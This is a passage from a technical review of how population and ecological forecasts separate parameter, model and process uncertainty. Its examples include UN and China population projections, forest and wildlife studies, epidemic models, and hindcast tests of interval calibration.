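When analysts replace the median rate in this way, they rescale all 2,000 trajectories by the same ratio, which also changes the spread. Suppose the model gives a median of 4 per 1,000 with an 80% interval from 1 to 7, and an analyst prefers a median of 1. Dividing every trajectory by four gives an interval from 0.25 to 1.75 and cuts the variance by a factor of sixteen, though the analyst only had an opinion about the median. For the 32 countries with imposed rates, the share of uncertainty attributed to migration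 may reflect this rescaling as much as the country's history.

Migration uncertainty affects world and national population projections differently. In every trajectory, the UN Population Division adjusts net migration to sum to zero across all countries. Migration uncertainty can therefore affect world population only indirectly, when people move between countries with different birth and death rates. In a small country with low fertility and large migration flows, it can be the largest source of uncertainty. The United Nations warns that any long-range assumption about migration is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect".

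The equation for migration also affects the width of projection intervals. In a University of Washington thesis, Welch adjusted net migration rates for the population's age structure and obtained narrower long-term intervals. Young adults migrate most, so part of the variation in a crude rate comes from changes in the number of young adults. A model that accounts for age structure does not have to treat that part as random.

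### Successive world projections

The 2024 revision remains the current one. Gerland (2025), who led the team that produced it, described the series as biennial, but the next revision has reportedly been delayed until 2027. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the 2024 revision projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

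The 2017 revision projected a population of 11.2 billion in 2100, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 13.2 billion. The new figure lies inside that interval, but the central projection fell by 1.15 standard deviations in seven years, using the standard deviation of about 0.87 billion implied by the lower half of the old interval. The estimated chance of a peak this century rose over the same period.

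Under the law of total variance, the variance of a projection equals the variance of its future revisions plus the average variance that remains after them. Revisions should therefore typically reach a full standard deviation only when they remove all the uncertainty, and seven years of data cannot do that for a projection more than eighty years ahead. One large revision may be bad luck, or it may mean that the 2017 interval was too narrow or that changes in method between the revisions moved the projection. Such changes in method are model uncertainty, which the interval could not include.

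### Five projections of China

Projections for China allow a clearer comparison between institutions, because several have projected its population for the same year. Qi (2026), in *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem*, adds a new model and lists four others. The new model keeps the exact accounting of the cohort-component method but takes its fertility and survival rates from neural networks, which are flexible equations with many adjustable constants. Qi fitted the networks to Chinese records from 1950 to 2024 and drew 4,000 sets of constants from the posterior distribution. The model does not include migration.

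| Projection | China in 2050 (billions) | How it treats fertility |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 revision | 1.21–1.26 | Long-run level pooled across countries |
| China Population and Development Research Center | 1.24 | Not specified in the comparison |
| YuWa Population Research Group, medium variant | 1.23 | Stays near 1.05 children per woman |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | 1.18 | Depends on education, contraception and urbanisation |
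| Qi | 1.186 ± 0.027 | Learned from Chinese records, then a random walk |

The ± 0.027 is one standard deviation, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.13 to 1.24 billion. The research center's 1.24 billion lies two standard deviations above the new estimate. Someone who trusted either projection alone would consider the other unlikely.

With the midpoint of the United Nations range, the five central figures have a standard deviation of 0.026 billion, almost the same as the 0.027 billion within Qi's model. If every model had Qi's internal spread and deserved equal weight, the choice of model would contribute nearly half of the total variance and raise the combined standard deviation to 0.037 billion. That figure is probably too low, because all five models depend on the same disputed Chinese birth statistics, and the spread between them does not reflect errors they share.

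Leaving out migration matters less here, because a net loss of 300,000 people a year would lower the 2050 figure by about 8 million, well within one standard deviation. Fertility matters more, as the age groups show. Qi puts the share of people aged 65 and over in 2050 at 30.5%, give or take 0.8 points, and the share of children at 9.1%, give or take 1.3. Relative to the size of each share, the uncertainty is over five times as large for children as for older people, the same pattern as in Norway.

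Qi reports that the projections stayed stable after halving or doubling the width of the priors and after changing the layout of the networks, but these tests cover only one family of equations. The paper also presents the United Nations method as a set of fixed high, medium and low variants, although the UN's official projections have been probabilistic since 2015.

### Estonia and the width of the total

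In *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) do not divide uncertainty into components. They fit a time-series model to past population density, express the width of its interval as a percentage of its central forecast, and apply that percentage to an existing cohort-component projection. The US Census Bureau projects that Estonia will have 970,580 people in 2050. The model's 95% interval extends 42% above and below its central forecast, which gives a range of 558,826 to 1,382,334 people.

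The paper labels the density series as the world's, but its forecast of about 25 people per square kilometre fits Estonia, and the world already has more than 50. Multiplying that forecast by Estonia's area gives 1.07 million people, 100,000 more than the projection the paper attaches the interval to. The method discards this gap, which is part of model uncertainty. If the two forecasts had equal weights, the gap would contribute about 5% of the variance.

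The interval also widens quickly, from ±8% in 2030 to ±42% in 2050. Its width grows more than proportionally with the projection horizon, which is typical of a model in which an unusually high or low growth rate tends to persist. For comparison, the Norwegian simulations imply a 95% interval of roughly ±17% after 29 years.

Swanson and Tayman report that their approach also gives wider intervals for world population than the United Nations does. The United Nations may be leaving out a real source of uncertainty, or a model of total numbers may be ignoring useful information that the cohort-component method includes, such as how many women will reach childbearing age in the next fifteen years. In the US state of Washington, their intervals were wider than those from a Bayesian cohort-component method for Ferry County, with about 7,500 people, and narrower for King County, with 2.7 million.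 For the whole state, they were wider at 10 and 20 years and narrower at 30. Since the approach yields only a total, it cannot show whether births, migration or the choice of equation caused any of these differences.

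## What separations have found for animals, forests and epidemics

Studies that separate the sources of uncertainty for animal populations, forests and epidemics have reached widely different results. Sampling error dominates a projection for geese, modelling assumptions dominate one for a Brazilian forest, and process error is the largest source in a reconstruction of a New England forest. The studies cover different populations, but they also include different sources of uncertainty and classify them differently.

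### Geese, thrushes and mussels

Gauthier and colleagues projected the population of the migratory greater snow goose over 40 years with a model of its full annual cycle. They separated five sources of uncertainty: the climate scenario, the structure of the population model, year-to-year variation in climate, environmental variation that climate does not explain, and sampling variance in the estimated parameters. The population was projected to increase slowly, with a wide range. Sampling variance soon exceeded process variance and became the largest source, much as the parameter share h/(h + T) grows with h for the example stock. The climate scenarios, which cover both future emissions and the choice of climate model, contributed less than 3% of the total variance.

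That 3% measures only the effect of not knowing which climate will come. Uncertainty about how strongly geese respond to a given climate counts as parameter uncertainty, so climate may still matter a lot to them. Suppose each degree of warming lowers a bird population's yearly log growth by 0.010, with a standard error of 0.010, and temperature over the next 40 years averages 1.0 °C above today's, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C between scenarios. The uncertain response gives the log of the population a standard deviation of 40 × 0.010 × 1.0 = 0.40, and the uncertain climate adds 40 × 0.010 × 0.3 = 0.12. The response contributes about eleven times as much variance as the climate, so more years of bird data would improve this projection far more than better climate models would.

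Management can also change a population's growth rate. According to *The greater snow goose Anser caerulescens atlanticus*, projecting the growth of the 1990s forward would have given a population of up to 3 million birds. Managers introduced control measures, and estimates since 1999 have stayed between 700,000 and 1,000,000. More data from the 1990s would have given a more precise estimate of that decade's growth rate, but would not have helped predict the change in policy.

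Some models place animals on a map, which is itself an uncertain input. Minor, McDonald and colleagues (2008), in *Uncertainty in spatially explicit population models*, tested six sources of uncertainty in such a model of the wood thrush, a songbird, in the fragmented forest of the North Carolina Piedmont. The sources were the habitat map, the rule for how birds disperse, the distance they disperse, clutch size, the effect of forest edges, and the model's own randomness. The habitat map had the largest effect. Including all six sources gave much wider intervals than including only the usual ones.

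Errors in the map do not fit neatly into the division between parameters, model and process. If the map shows woodland where there is a field, the model will put breeding thrushes there in every year of every trajectory. The mistake therefore persists like a parameter error, but collecting more data on thrush survival would not correct it. Most of the six sources of uncertainty also interacted, so the share attributed to each would depend on how the analyst allocates the interactions. Minor and colleagues report that all six had statistically significant effects, but significance is a poor guide to their size, because a modeller can make almost any real effect significant by running more simulations.

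For blue mussels, the structure of the population model changed the conclusion. Zylstra and Zipkin (2021), in *Accounting for sources of uncertainty when forecasting population responses to climate change*, describe how Jaatinen and colleagues (2021) monitored mussel density for 17 years at six sites off southern Finland. Individual mussels cannot be tracked, so the team modelled changes in density. Leaving out salinity, which they also included, the fullest of their three models has the form

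log growth = r − b × density + c × temperature + d × density × temperature

The simplest model omits the b and d terms, so crowding has no effect. The second, a Ricker model, includes b, which makes growth fall as density rises. The third also includes d, which lets the effect of warming depend on density.

When Jaatinen and colleagues projected all three models under warmer and less salty conditions, density dependence made the harm from climate change worse, even though high temperatures in the past data did less harm than expected where mussels were dense. One possible reason is that dense beds lose this protection as they thin out. Density dependence also sets a level at which growth stops, and warming can lower that level. In the second model, if warming cuts growth at very low density from 0.15 to 0.05 a year, the level falls by two thirds.

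Jaatinen and colleagues compared the models by the probability that the population declines, which, unlike the between-model variance, also reflects differences in spread.

### Two forests with different answers

Valle and colleagues separated model uncertainty from the other sources for a tropical forest. In Valle, Staudhammer and colleagues (2009), *The importance of multimodel projections to assess uncertainty*, the forest is at Tapajós in the Brazilian Amazon, and the projection runs for 100 years. Their model, SYMFOR, simulates the establishment, growth and death of individual trees. They projected basal area, which is the total cross-section of the tree trunks, with three versions of the model:

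- The baseline version uses the equations as fitted to the forest plots.
- The equilibrium version adjusts death and recruitment rates until the mix of species in an undisturbed forest stays roughly constant for a century. Forest modellers often assume such a balance.
- The growth version uses the average growth of a tree's species group whenever the tree's size and competition fall outside the range of the data.

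They ran every version 20 times from each of 15 quarter-hectare plots, first for an undisturbed forest and then for a heavily logged one. To measure parameter uncertainty, they ran the baseline version twice with each of 250 random parameter sets per plot, and assumed that the result applied to the other versions. They then combined the versions with equal weights, and again with weights based on the data.

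| After 100 years, or as stated | Equal weights | Weights from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from assumptions, undisturbed forest | 95% | 66% |
| Share of variance from assumptions, logged forest | 97% | 89% |
| Increase in basal area, undisturbed forest | 13–40% | 26–36% |
| Years to regain basal area after logging | 20–80 | 20–30 |

The equilibrium version received a weight of almost zero when compared with the data. Valle and colleagues had kept every adjusted parameter within its 95% confidence interval, but the combination conflicted with the recruitment data. Parameter values that are each plausible can be implausible together, which is why analysts should draw parameters as complete sets.

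The remaining variance from assumptions comes from the difference between the baseline and growth versions, which had equal weights. They differ only in their treatment of trees outside the range of the data, which make up about 4% of all trees by the end of a run. The existing growth data could not show which treatment was better, because the two versions make the same predictions within that range. Measuring the growth of very large trees, or of trees under unusual competition, would be the obvious way to reduce this uncertainty.

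The shares of 66–97% are shares of the variance of the mean projection, which is much smaller than the variance among individual plots. Valle and colleagues calculated it by dividing the variance from starting conditions, chance and parameters by the number of observations behind each. With 15 plots and 20 runs per plot, this divides the variance between plots by 15 and the variance between runs by 300, but leaves the variance between model versions unchanged. Running more simulations would therefore raise the share attributed to assumptions.

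Within each version, differences between plots made up most of the variance of the mean. In a rough calculation, multiplying the within-version variance by 15, the smallest of the divisors, limits the share from assumptions for a single plot to about 57% in the undisturbed forest and 65% in the logged one with equal weights. With weights from the data, the limits are about 11% and 35%. The published shares suit questions about the average of the whole forest, but even there the division understates parameter uncertainty. An error in an estimated death rate affects every plot, and drawing more parameter sets does not make the estimate more accurate.

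Raiho, Dietze and colleagues (2020), in *Determinants of predictability in multi-decadal forest community and carbon dynamics*, found that process uncertainty contributed most to the uncertainty in projections of a New England forest. They produced a hindcast, a projection of a past period, for a 2.9-hectare plot at Harvard Forest from 1960 to 2010. Their model, LINKAGES, simulates how trees of five species are born, grow and die in response to soil moisture, warmth, light and nitrogen.

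Complex forest models rarely come with an estimate of process error, so Raiho and colleagues first had to obtain one. They used a method similar to the Kalman filter, with yearly biomass estimates from tree rings in place of counts. Process error is the mismatch between the model and the data that remains after allowing for measurement error and the other sources of uncertainty. They also estimated how the errors for different species vary together, which standard methods usually treat as known.

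They then ran eight hindcasts in two groups of four. Each group added sources of uncertainty one after another, from demographic randomness alone to the full set with parameters, weather and process error. One group started from states produced by running the model until it settled down, and the other started from states that also used field data.

| Source | Share of hindcast uncertainty |
|---|---|
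| Process error | 49.1% |
| Weather | 32.5% |
| Parameters | 18.3% |
| Demographic randomness | 0.09% |

Forest modellers had commonly assumed that chance births and deaths of individual trees cause most of the uncertainty in this kind of model. If the width of an interval is proportional to the standard deviation, an interval based on these chance events alone would be only about 3% as wide as the full one. These shares add up to 100% without starting conditions, but starting conditions also mattered. Their uncertainty declined very little over the 50 years, and using field data to set them made the hindcasts much more accurate.

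The share for weather comes from 89 reconstructions of past weather. A forecast to 2075 would also have to include uncertainty about future weather and emissions, which could raise this share considerably.

The process share includes both random events and errors in the model's equations. Raiho and colleagues define process uncertainty as the model's inability to predict the true state, including errors from simplifications and assumptions. Gypsy moths stripped the forest of leaves in 1981, and LINKAGES does not model insects, so any resulting loss of growth counts as process error. An error in the equation for how red oak responds to shade also counts. The moth outbreak may never recur, but the equation error would affect every future year.

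### Chance in epidemics

Demographic randomness contributed almost nothing in the Harvard Forest but can be very important in an epidemic. *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* identifies small populations and the early phase of an outbreak as situations where chance is especially important. A few early cases may infect nobody or start many chains of infection that grow together.

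A simple calculation shows how long early luck lasts. Suppose each case infects R others on average, with a variance of v, and the outbreak starts with n cases. If R is above 1, the variance in the number of cases, divided by the square of the mean, settles after several generations of infection at

v / (n R (R − 1))

With R = 2 and v = 2, as in a Poisson distribution, this ratio is 1/n. The standard deviation is as large as the mean when an epidemic starts from one case, and 10% of the mean when it starts from 100. If a few people infect many others and most infect nobody, v might be 10, and the standard deviation from 100 cases rises to 22% of the mean.

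If R is uncertain by 10%, the error compounds over ten generations and gives the log of the number of cases a standard deviation of about 1.0. With 100 initial cases, chance contributes only about 1% of the variance. When R is close to 1, cases no longer grow fast enough to limit the relative effect of chance, and the ratio becomes gv/n after g generations. With 100 cases and v = 1, chance gives a standard deviation of 32% after ten generations, and it continues to grow.

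Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, derived a more general formula that follows infections through continuous time and lets the rate of infection change. It divides the variance from chance into three parts: variation in how long people stay infectious, variation in how many people they infect, and uncertainty carried over from earlier infections. In a simulated epidemic with known parameters, the third part soon became the largest. A second wave with fewer expected infections than the first had a larger variance because uncertainty carried over from the first.

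Penn and colleagues also applied their method to two real epidemics, including the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. For SARS, they estimated the transmission rate from daily cases and forecast from day 60. Including chance made the forecast uncertainty 1.3 times as large as parameter uncertainty alone. If that ratio compares standard deviations, chance accounts for about 41% of the variance. This share is rough because they simulated chance only at the two ends of the interval for the transmission rate, 0.38 and 0.83, instead of drawing rates from the whole distribution. They also held the rate constant after day 60, which leaves out changes in behaviour and control measures.

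The second case was COVID-19 in the United Kingdom from 31 January to 16 March 2020. Penn and colleagues used only what was largely known by then, including a reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) between 2 and 4. With chance included, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths as it did. Even if all transmission had stopped on 17 March, deaths could still have reached 2.5 times the actual number. These figures are worst cases for a policymaker, not shares of variance, so they can't be ranked against the percentages for forests or geese.

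Penn and colleagues acknowledge that their method overstates uncertainty by assuming that infected people mix evenly with everyone and behave independently, since real contact networks limit how far an infection can spread. They also acknowledge that leaving out cultural and economic factors understates it. Their division of uncertainty does not include errors in the model's structure, and *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* points out that changing a model's inputs cannot reveal such errors.

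### Why the shares differ

The four studies with numerical results differ in almost every choice that affects a share.

| Population | Quantity and horizon | Errors in the equations | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater snow goose | Number of birds, 40 years | Separate source | Sampling variance dominates; climate scenarios under 3% |
| Tapajós forest | Mean basal area, 100 years | Separate source | Assumptions 66–97% |
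| Harvard Forest plot | Biomass, 50 past years | Part of process uncertainty | Process error 49.1% |
| SARS in Hong Kong | Daily cases, from day 60 | Left out | Total 1.3 times parameter uncertainty alone |

Each source's share of the variance depends on which other sources a study includes. If Raiho and colleagues had left out process error, as most projections with complex forest models do, weather would have accounted for 64% of the remaining variance and parameters for 36%, about twice the shares they reported. For climate-driven wildlife projections, Zylstra and Zipkin list six sources: the structure, parameters and unexplained variation of the population model, and the climate model, emissions scenario and weather. A study that includes three of them will report larger shares for those three than a study that includes all six.

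How a study classifies structural error can reverse its main conclusion. If all the process error in the Harvard Forest hindcast came from wrong equations, model uncertainty would contribute 49%. If half of it did, model uncertainty would contribute about 25%, less than weather. The total process error doesn't show how much came from wrong equations. That share matters at long horizons because the error from an equation that is wrong in the same direction every year accumulates, like an error in the example stock's drift.

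Demographic randomness accounted for 0.09% of the uncertainty in the Harvard Forest study and about 56% of the variance in the wheatear study. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Knape and colleagues analysed yearly growth in a population of 50 to 120 breeding male wheatears, whereas Raiho and colleagues analysed total biomass at Harvard Forest over five decades. Population size also matters, since with the same s_d², demographic randomness adds 10,000 times as much variance to the yearly growth of 80 birds as to that of 800,000 geese.

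*Occupancy times for time-dependent stage-structured models* divides the variance in how long an individual spends in certain stages of its life into demographic and environmental parts. In its example, almost all the variance is demographic. Environmental variation could still dominate the growth of the whole population, because chance deaths average out across a large herd but not within the life of one animal.

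The shares also depend on the horizon, the length of the record and the sensitivity in Dietze's linear formula. Two studies can report different shares because one has poorer data or because its population responds more strongly, and readers can't tell which from the shares alone.

Several comparisons are therefore unsafe. The 66–97% for Tapajós is a share of the variance of a mean, with structural error counted separately, while the 49.1% for Harvard Forest is a share of hindcast variance, with structural error included in the process term. The two figures therefore do not show that theory is weaker in the Amazon or that chance is more important in New England. The goose result does not show that climate scenarios can be ignored for other species, at longer horizons, or in populations near a climatic limit. The thrush and mussel studies show that maps and model structure can matter a great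 deal, but neither provides a percentage to compare with the others.

Comparisons within a single study are safer because the sources and methods stay the same. At Tapajós, for example, the share from assumptions was larger in the logged forest than in the undisturbed one under both sets of weights. Valle and colleagues conclude that a shared assumption can bias even a comparison between two management plans, because its effect may depend on the plan. A forester who wants to know how much logging changes the forest should calculate the difference between logged and unlogged projections under each version of the model, then divide the variance of that difference among its sources.

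## Checking a separation against what happened

Suppose the example stock has 700 animals after ten years, below its 80% range of 740 to 2,010, which included parameter uncertainty. True mean growth may have been lower than 0.02, the winters may have been unusually bad, or the land may have run out of food. The final count alone is not enough to tell which.

The model can divide the miss between shocks and drift only by using the variances it already assumes. At ten years, the shocks have a variance of 0.10 and the drift's error has a variance of 0.05, so the best estimate under the model is that two thirds of the miss came from shocks and one third from the drift, whatever the outcome. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of world population projections, repeats Alho's list of error sources but warns that they are "not always empirically distinguishable".

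The total variance can also be correct when the separation is wrong. Suppose an analyst counts the example stock's measurement error as process variance, which raises the yearly variance from 0.010 to 0.015, and leaves out parameter uncertainty. Her ten-year variance is 0.15, the correct total, so no test of ten-year forecasts would reveal either mistake. At 50 years, her variance would be 0.75 instead of 1.75.

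### Hindcasts and interval coverage

The usual test is a hindcast, in which the analyst projects from a past date, using only information available on that date, and compares the result with later data. If the model takes winter severity as an input, for example, the analyst has to forecast the winters too, or the test leaves out part of the uncertainty.

Many published tests break this rule. For *Increased adoption of best practices in ecological forecasting enables comparisons of forecastability* (2021), Lewis, Woelmer and colleagues read 254 papers that had passed their first screening for ecological forecasts up to ten years ahead. They rejected 76, typically because the forecast used data from after its starting date. Of the remaining 178, only 45% included uncertainty in their forecasts.

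With intervals, the analyst can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. If she leaves parameter uncertainty out of the example stock's projection, her 80% intervals will contain about 70% of outcomes at ten years and 51% at 50 years. Detecting the ten-year shortfall takes many cases. The standard error of an 80% coverage rate over n independent outcomes is √(0.16/n), so a gap of ten percentage points reaches two standard errors only when n is 64, which for a single herd means 640 years of data if the ten-year periods don't overlap.

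Demographers get more cases by pooling countries, but pooling can hide errors that cancel out. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, refitted the United Nations fertility model to data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006 and projected 144 populations fifteen years ahead from each date. Overall, the intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes. But among populations that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, the 80% intervals contained only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years of the projections. Over all fifteen years, 19.6% of outcomes in this group fell below the intervals, about twice the expected share, so the model predicted stable or rising fertility too often.

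Coverage can also be too high. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) describes a hindcast for 2010–2015 in which the 80% intervals for total population contained 97% of outcomes, although coverage for death rates was close to the stated levels. The excess width probably came from a component other than mortality, or from the way the method combined the components.

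### Proper scores

Coverage alone is easy to satisfy. A forecaster could reach exactly 80% coverage by publishing a very wide interval for four countries out of five and a very narrow one for the fifth. A proper score removes the incentive to do this, because a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what she believes.

A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With X and X′ as two independent draws from the forecast and y as the outcome,

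CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. If a forecast gives a herd equal chances of having 900 or 1,100 animals and the outcome is 1,100, the draws are on average 100 animals from the outcome and 100 from each other, so the score is 100 − 50 = 50. For the same outcome, a forecast of exactly 1,000 animals scores 100, and one with equal chances of 500 and 1,500 scores 250.

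The CRPS depends much more on the accuracy of the central forecast than on the correctness of its width. Leaving parameter uncertainty out of the example stock's projection worsens the average score by only 1% at ten years and 7% at 50. The logarithmic score, which uses the probability density the forecast gave to the outcome, penalizes overly narrow intervals more heavily. An analyst who wants to test the spread should therefore report coverage or the logarithmic score alongside the CRPS.

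Scores calculated by age can hint at which component went wrong. *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Keilman, 2020) scored forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway for the year 2010. The age pattern of the Norwegian scores reflected the forecast's underestimate of immigration after the European Union expanded. The French forecast scored badly because its starting population was wrong. An accurate total can hide errors at different ages. The National Research Council found that 15-year United Nations projections for Europe and Northern America had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over.

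### Why successive errors are not independent tests

An analyst with a 60-year record of the example stock could fit the model to the first 20 years, forecast the next ten, then move forward a year and repeat, to get 31 forecasts. But neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten yearly shocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.9. The 40 years after the first fit contain only four ten-year periods that do not overlap. The hindcasts for England and Wales had the same weakness.

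The fertility hindcasts show how strong this dependence can be. A country's distance from its projection tends to persist over time. Each population contributed about 45 outcomes, fifteen from each starting date. If these were independent, 95% intervals would contain all 45 in about 10% of populations. The intervals from the neural network that Ciganda and colleagues tested alongside the United Nations model contained every outcome in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of outcomes in another 6%.

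Ciganda and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their comparisons by resampling whole populations, keeping each one's three starting dates together. This accounts for dependence among forecasts for the same population but treats different populations as independent. In 2006, the four populations with fertility below 1.2 children per woman were Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea. Both the United Nations model and the neural network predicted a rise in all four, but fertility fell in all four. Because these failures are related, they count more like one failed test than four.

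### How errors grow with the horizon

Errors from different sources grow at different rates, which gives an indirect test of the separation. For a random walk such as the example stock, the typical error from yearly shocks grows with the square root of the horizon, while the error from a wrong drift grows in proportion to the horizon.

The National Research Council measured errors in national projections that the United Nations, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994, treating the United Nations' 1998 estimates as the truth. The table gives the average absolute error after correcting for wrong starting populations. The other columns start from the same 2.4% and show how the error would grow under three explanations.

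| Horizon (years) | Observed error | Independent shocks | Lasting error | Shocks to the growth rate that fade by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 7.5% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 4.8% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| 25 | 12.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| 30 | 15.6% | 5.9% | 14.4% | 15.5% |

Independent shocks clearly do not fit, and a lasting error fits well. But the last column, which contains only process uncertainty, fits about as well. In that model, a baby boom raises growth for years before it fades, so the extra people accumulate much as they would under a wrong drift. The test can therefore separate short-lived errors from persistent ones, but it cannot show whether a persistent error came from a bad estimate, a wrong equation or chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the 30-year errors come from only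 two forecasts, both made in the early 1970s.

Comparing populations of different sizes offers a similar test for demographic randomness, which averages out in large populations. Suppose an interval allows only for chance in individual cases, but the forecast also has an unnoticed error with a standard deviation of 10%. With 100 expected cases, a 95% interval will contain about 83% of outcomes. With 10,000 cases, it will contain only about 15%, because the interval is ten times narrower relative to the forecast and the other error has not shrunk.

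*Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* reports 200 cancer forecasts for the five Nordic countries, made from data up to 1987 for the years 1993–97. The 95% intervals contained 52% of the outcomes overall, but 88% in Iceland, the smallest country, and 25% in Sweden, the largest. The error left out of the intervals is therefore probably one that affects everybody together, such as a change in a cancer's trend or in how doctors detect it.

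### Adding one source at a time

An analyst can also repeat a hindcast with one more source of uncertainty and see whether calibration improves. When Liu and Raftery added uncertainty about past fertility, coverage rose almost exactly to the stated levels. This is good evidence that the earlier model left out some uncertainty, but weaker evidence that the missing part was uncertainty about past fertility, since almost any extra variance would have raised coverage.

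A statistical correction can improve the coverage of a model's intervals without identifying the source of the missing uncertainty. *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* (2026) describes a mortality model whose 95% intervals contained 86.9% of outcomes and whose 80% intervals contained 75.7%. Calibration with a single factor of 1.57 raised these figures to 93.7% and 87.3%, leaving the 95% intervals slightly too narrow and the 80% intervals too wide. If the factor multiplies the width of the intervals, the added variance makes up 59% of the new total, but the calculation does not show how much of it comes from parameters, equations or chance.

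The uncertainty that Liu and Raftery added is more credible as the missing source because they estimated its size from survey and census errors before comparing the projections with outcomes. It is large for Nigeria and Botswana and tiny for the United States, so the improvement in coverage should come mainly from countries with poor data, which a single factor would not predict. Comparing coverage between countries with poor data and countries with good data would be a stronger test than the average over all countries.

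### Errors that many populations share

Errors from local chance should largely cancel across countries. A common error in one direction suggests that the projections share a faulty assumption. In the United Nations forecast of 1973, the average error for 163 countries after 30 years was 16.7%, ignoring direction. If errors of that size were independent and normally distributed, the average signed error would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The projections were 4.3% too high on average, more than two and a half standard errors from zero.

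The shared part accounts for only about 4% of the error variance in a typical country, but for most of the variance in the average over 163 countries, where the separate errors cancel. An analyst should therefore test averages as well as single populations. *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) tests both for the regions of 47 countries. Suppose the errors for ten regions each have a standard deviation of 0.2 children and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. A model that treats the regions as independent can have correct 80% intervals for each region, yet its 80% interval for their average will contain the outcome only about 42% of the time.

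Errors shared across countries do not always mean the model is wrong, because a pandemic also moves many countries in the same direction. Comparing two models on the same data and outcomes removes this ambiguity, since chance affects both equally. For populations that started below 1.5 children per woman, Ciganda and colleagues found that the United Nations model overestimated fertility by 0.08 children per woman on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years. The neural network's average error was close to zero. That difference comes from the models, although the network may have benefited from a period that happened to suit it, since many of the fertility recoveries it missed had reversed by the most recent data.

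### Repeated populations

Process uncertainty can be measured directly if the same population is started more than once. For example, 20 herds of 1,000 animals could be started with the same mix of ages in places where the weather varies independently. The herds have the same true growth rate and the same forces act on them, whatever these are, so they differ only by chance. The variance of their log sizes after ten years estimates the process variance of 0.10 without any projection model, with a standard error of about 0.03.

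The average of the 20 herds tests the parameter and model contributions, because chance adds only 0.10/20 = 0.005 to its variance, a standard deviation of 0.07. If the average log stock is 0.3 below the projection, nearly all of the shortfall must come from the estimated drift or from the equations.

This works only if the weather varies independently between herds. Herds in one valley go through the same winters, so the differences between them would reflect little more than demographic randomness, with a variance of about 0.01 over ten years if s_d² is 1. Bad winters would lower the average across the herds and look like an error in the model. Biologists can replicate beetle populations in a laboratory, but they can't replicate Norway's population.

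### Which components went wrong in world projections

Demographers have more evidence about which component of population change (births, deaths or migration) caused an error than about which kind of uncertainty (parameter, model or process) did. Even the component is difficult to identify for the newer probabilistic forecasts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2026) notes that about 25 years of data now exist on their performance, but that it is not obvious how to assess the separate effects of the three components.

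For the older projections, the National Research Council regressed each country's error in projected population on the errors in its starting population, fertility, life expectancy and net migration, then left out one factor at a time to find the variance that only that factor explained. The starting population uniquely explained 55% of the variance in five-year projections but only 12% at 25 and 30 years. Fertility's share rose from 4% at five years to 27% at 30. Migration explained 25–32% at horizons of ten years or more, and mortality never explained more than 6%. These shares do not add up to 100% because some of the errors occur together and the regressions left 12–19% of the variance unexplained.

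Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, reanalysed most of the same forecasts with an exact identity. He had co-edited the Council's report. With P for population, t for the number of years, b, d and m for the average birth, death and net migration rates, and asterisks for projected values,

ln(P*/P) = ln(P₀*/P₀) + (b* − b)t − (d* − d)t + (m* − m)t

Suppose a ten-year projection starts 2% too high. Each year it overestimates births by 3 per thousand and deaths by 1 per thousand, and underestimates net migration by 1 per thousand. The four terms are about 0.02, 0.03, −0.01 and −0.01. The final population is about 3% too high, but the errors add up to 7% if their signs are ignored.

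Bulatao found that about 40% of the error cancelled out in this way. Before any cancellation, births accounted on average for 31% of the error in a country's projection, migration for 30%, the starting population for 22% and deaths for 17%. Forecasters expected too many births and too many deaths in 41% of projections, and too few of both in another 20%. A modeller who assumes that fertility and mortality errors are independent would therefore make the interval for total population too wide.

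In both analyses, the starting population matters most in short projections and mortality matters least overall. Bulatao gives the starting population a smaller share of the error at five years, probably because he averaged percentages over countries, whereas a regression gives most weight to the countries with the largest errors. In his data, the starting population's share was larger where the total error was larger.

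Neither analysis separates parameter, model and process uncertainty, but the pattern of errors provides some evidence about them. The error in projected migration rates did not grow with the horizon. It averaged 13.5 per thousand in countries where population growth had changed abruptly, for instance because of war, and 2.6 elsewhere. Much of it therefore seems to come from shocks that no forecaster could have foreseen. The average error in fertility grew from 0.4 children at five years to 0.8 at 20, which suggests lasting errors. Many of these began in the data, since a wrong starting level accounted for half of the variance in fertility errors that the Council could explain.

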